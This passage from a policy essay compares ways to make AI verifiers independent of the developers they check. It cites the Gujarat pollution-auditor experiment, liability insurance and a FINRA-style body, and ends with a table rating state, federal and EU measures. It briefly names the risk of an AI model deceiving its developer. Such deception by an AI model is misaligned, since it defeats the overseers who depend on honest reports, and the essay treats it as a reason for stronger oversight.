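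Experimental evidence on this question comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors accurately reported far more violations, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

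The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI model might deceive its developer. Even so, Congress could copy the design without giving up private verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign a licensed verifier to each developer and pay the verifier from fees that all developers owe. With only a few qualified verifiers, random assignment would matter less than it did in Gujarat, but developers would no longer choose their own verifiers.

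AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the damage with its own money. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite by shielding verifiers from the cost of their mistakes. Insurance should work best for accidents that are costly but not ruinous. A very large catastrophe could exceed the insurer's capital, and beyond that point the insurer, like the developer's shareholders, would have nothing more to lose.

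A rival proposal would create an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that supervises American securities brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it. FINRA sends its own examiners, and firms can't choose or dismiss them. It can demand records and sworn testimony from its members and their staff. If people refuse, it can ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and reviews its penalties.

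An AI version of FINRA would supply more of the five supports than a verifier that developers hire themselves, but its small membership would be a problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can anger one without much risk. A body for frontier developers might have six members, and one of them could provide a quarter of its budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid to the savings bank regulator that failed to restrain it. Developers would also be reluctant to share secrets with an organization that their competitors helped to run.

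FINRA's record is mixed too. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their authority. FINRA's review later found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. Courts may also limit how quickly such a body can act. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. An AI body would therefore probably need a government official to approve any order to stop a model.

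### The measures compared

In the table, "full" means a measure gives overseers a power or protection about as strong as the one nuclear or bank inspectors have against the firms they inspect, and "partial" means a weaker or narrower form. Control of money includes the power to stop a model's development or release, because AI laws mostly use that power instead of a budget. The last two columns cover people who examine a company's models or internal records, not state officials who only read its reports. The Illinois row covers only the state's audit rule, and the FRONTIER Act row describes the July text.

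| Measure | Status | Control of money | Subpoena | Penalties for lying | Protection from dismissal | Independent appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315, audit rule | Enacted; audits from 2028 | None | Partial | None | None | None |
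| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; voluntary for developers | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; voluntary for developers | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Full |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | None | None | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
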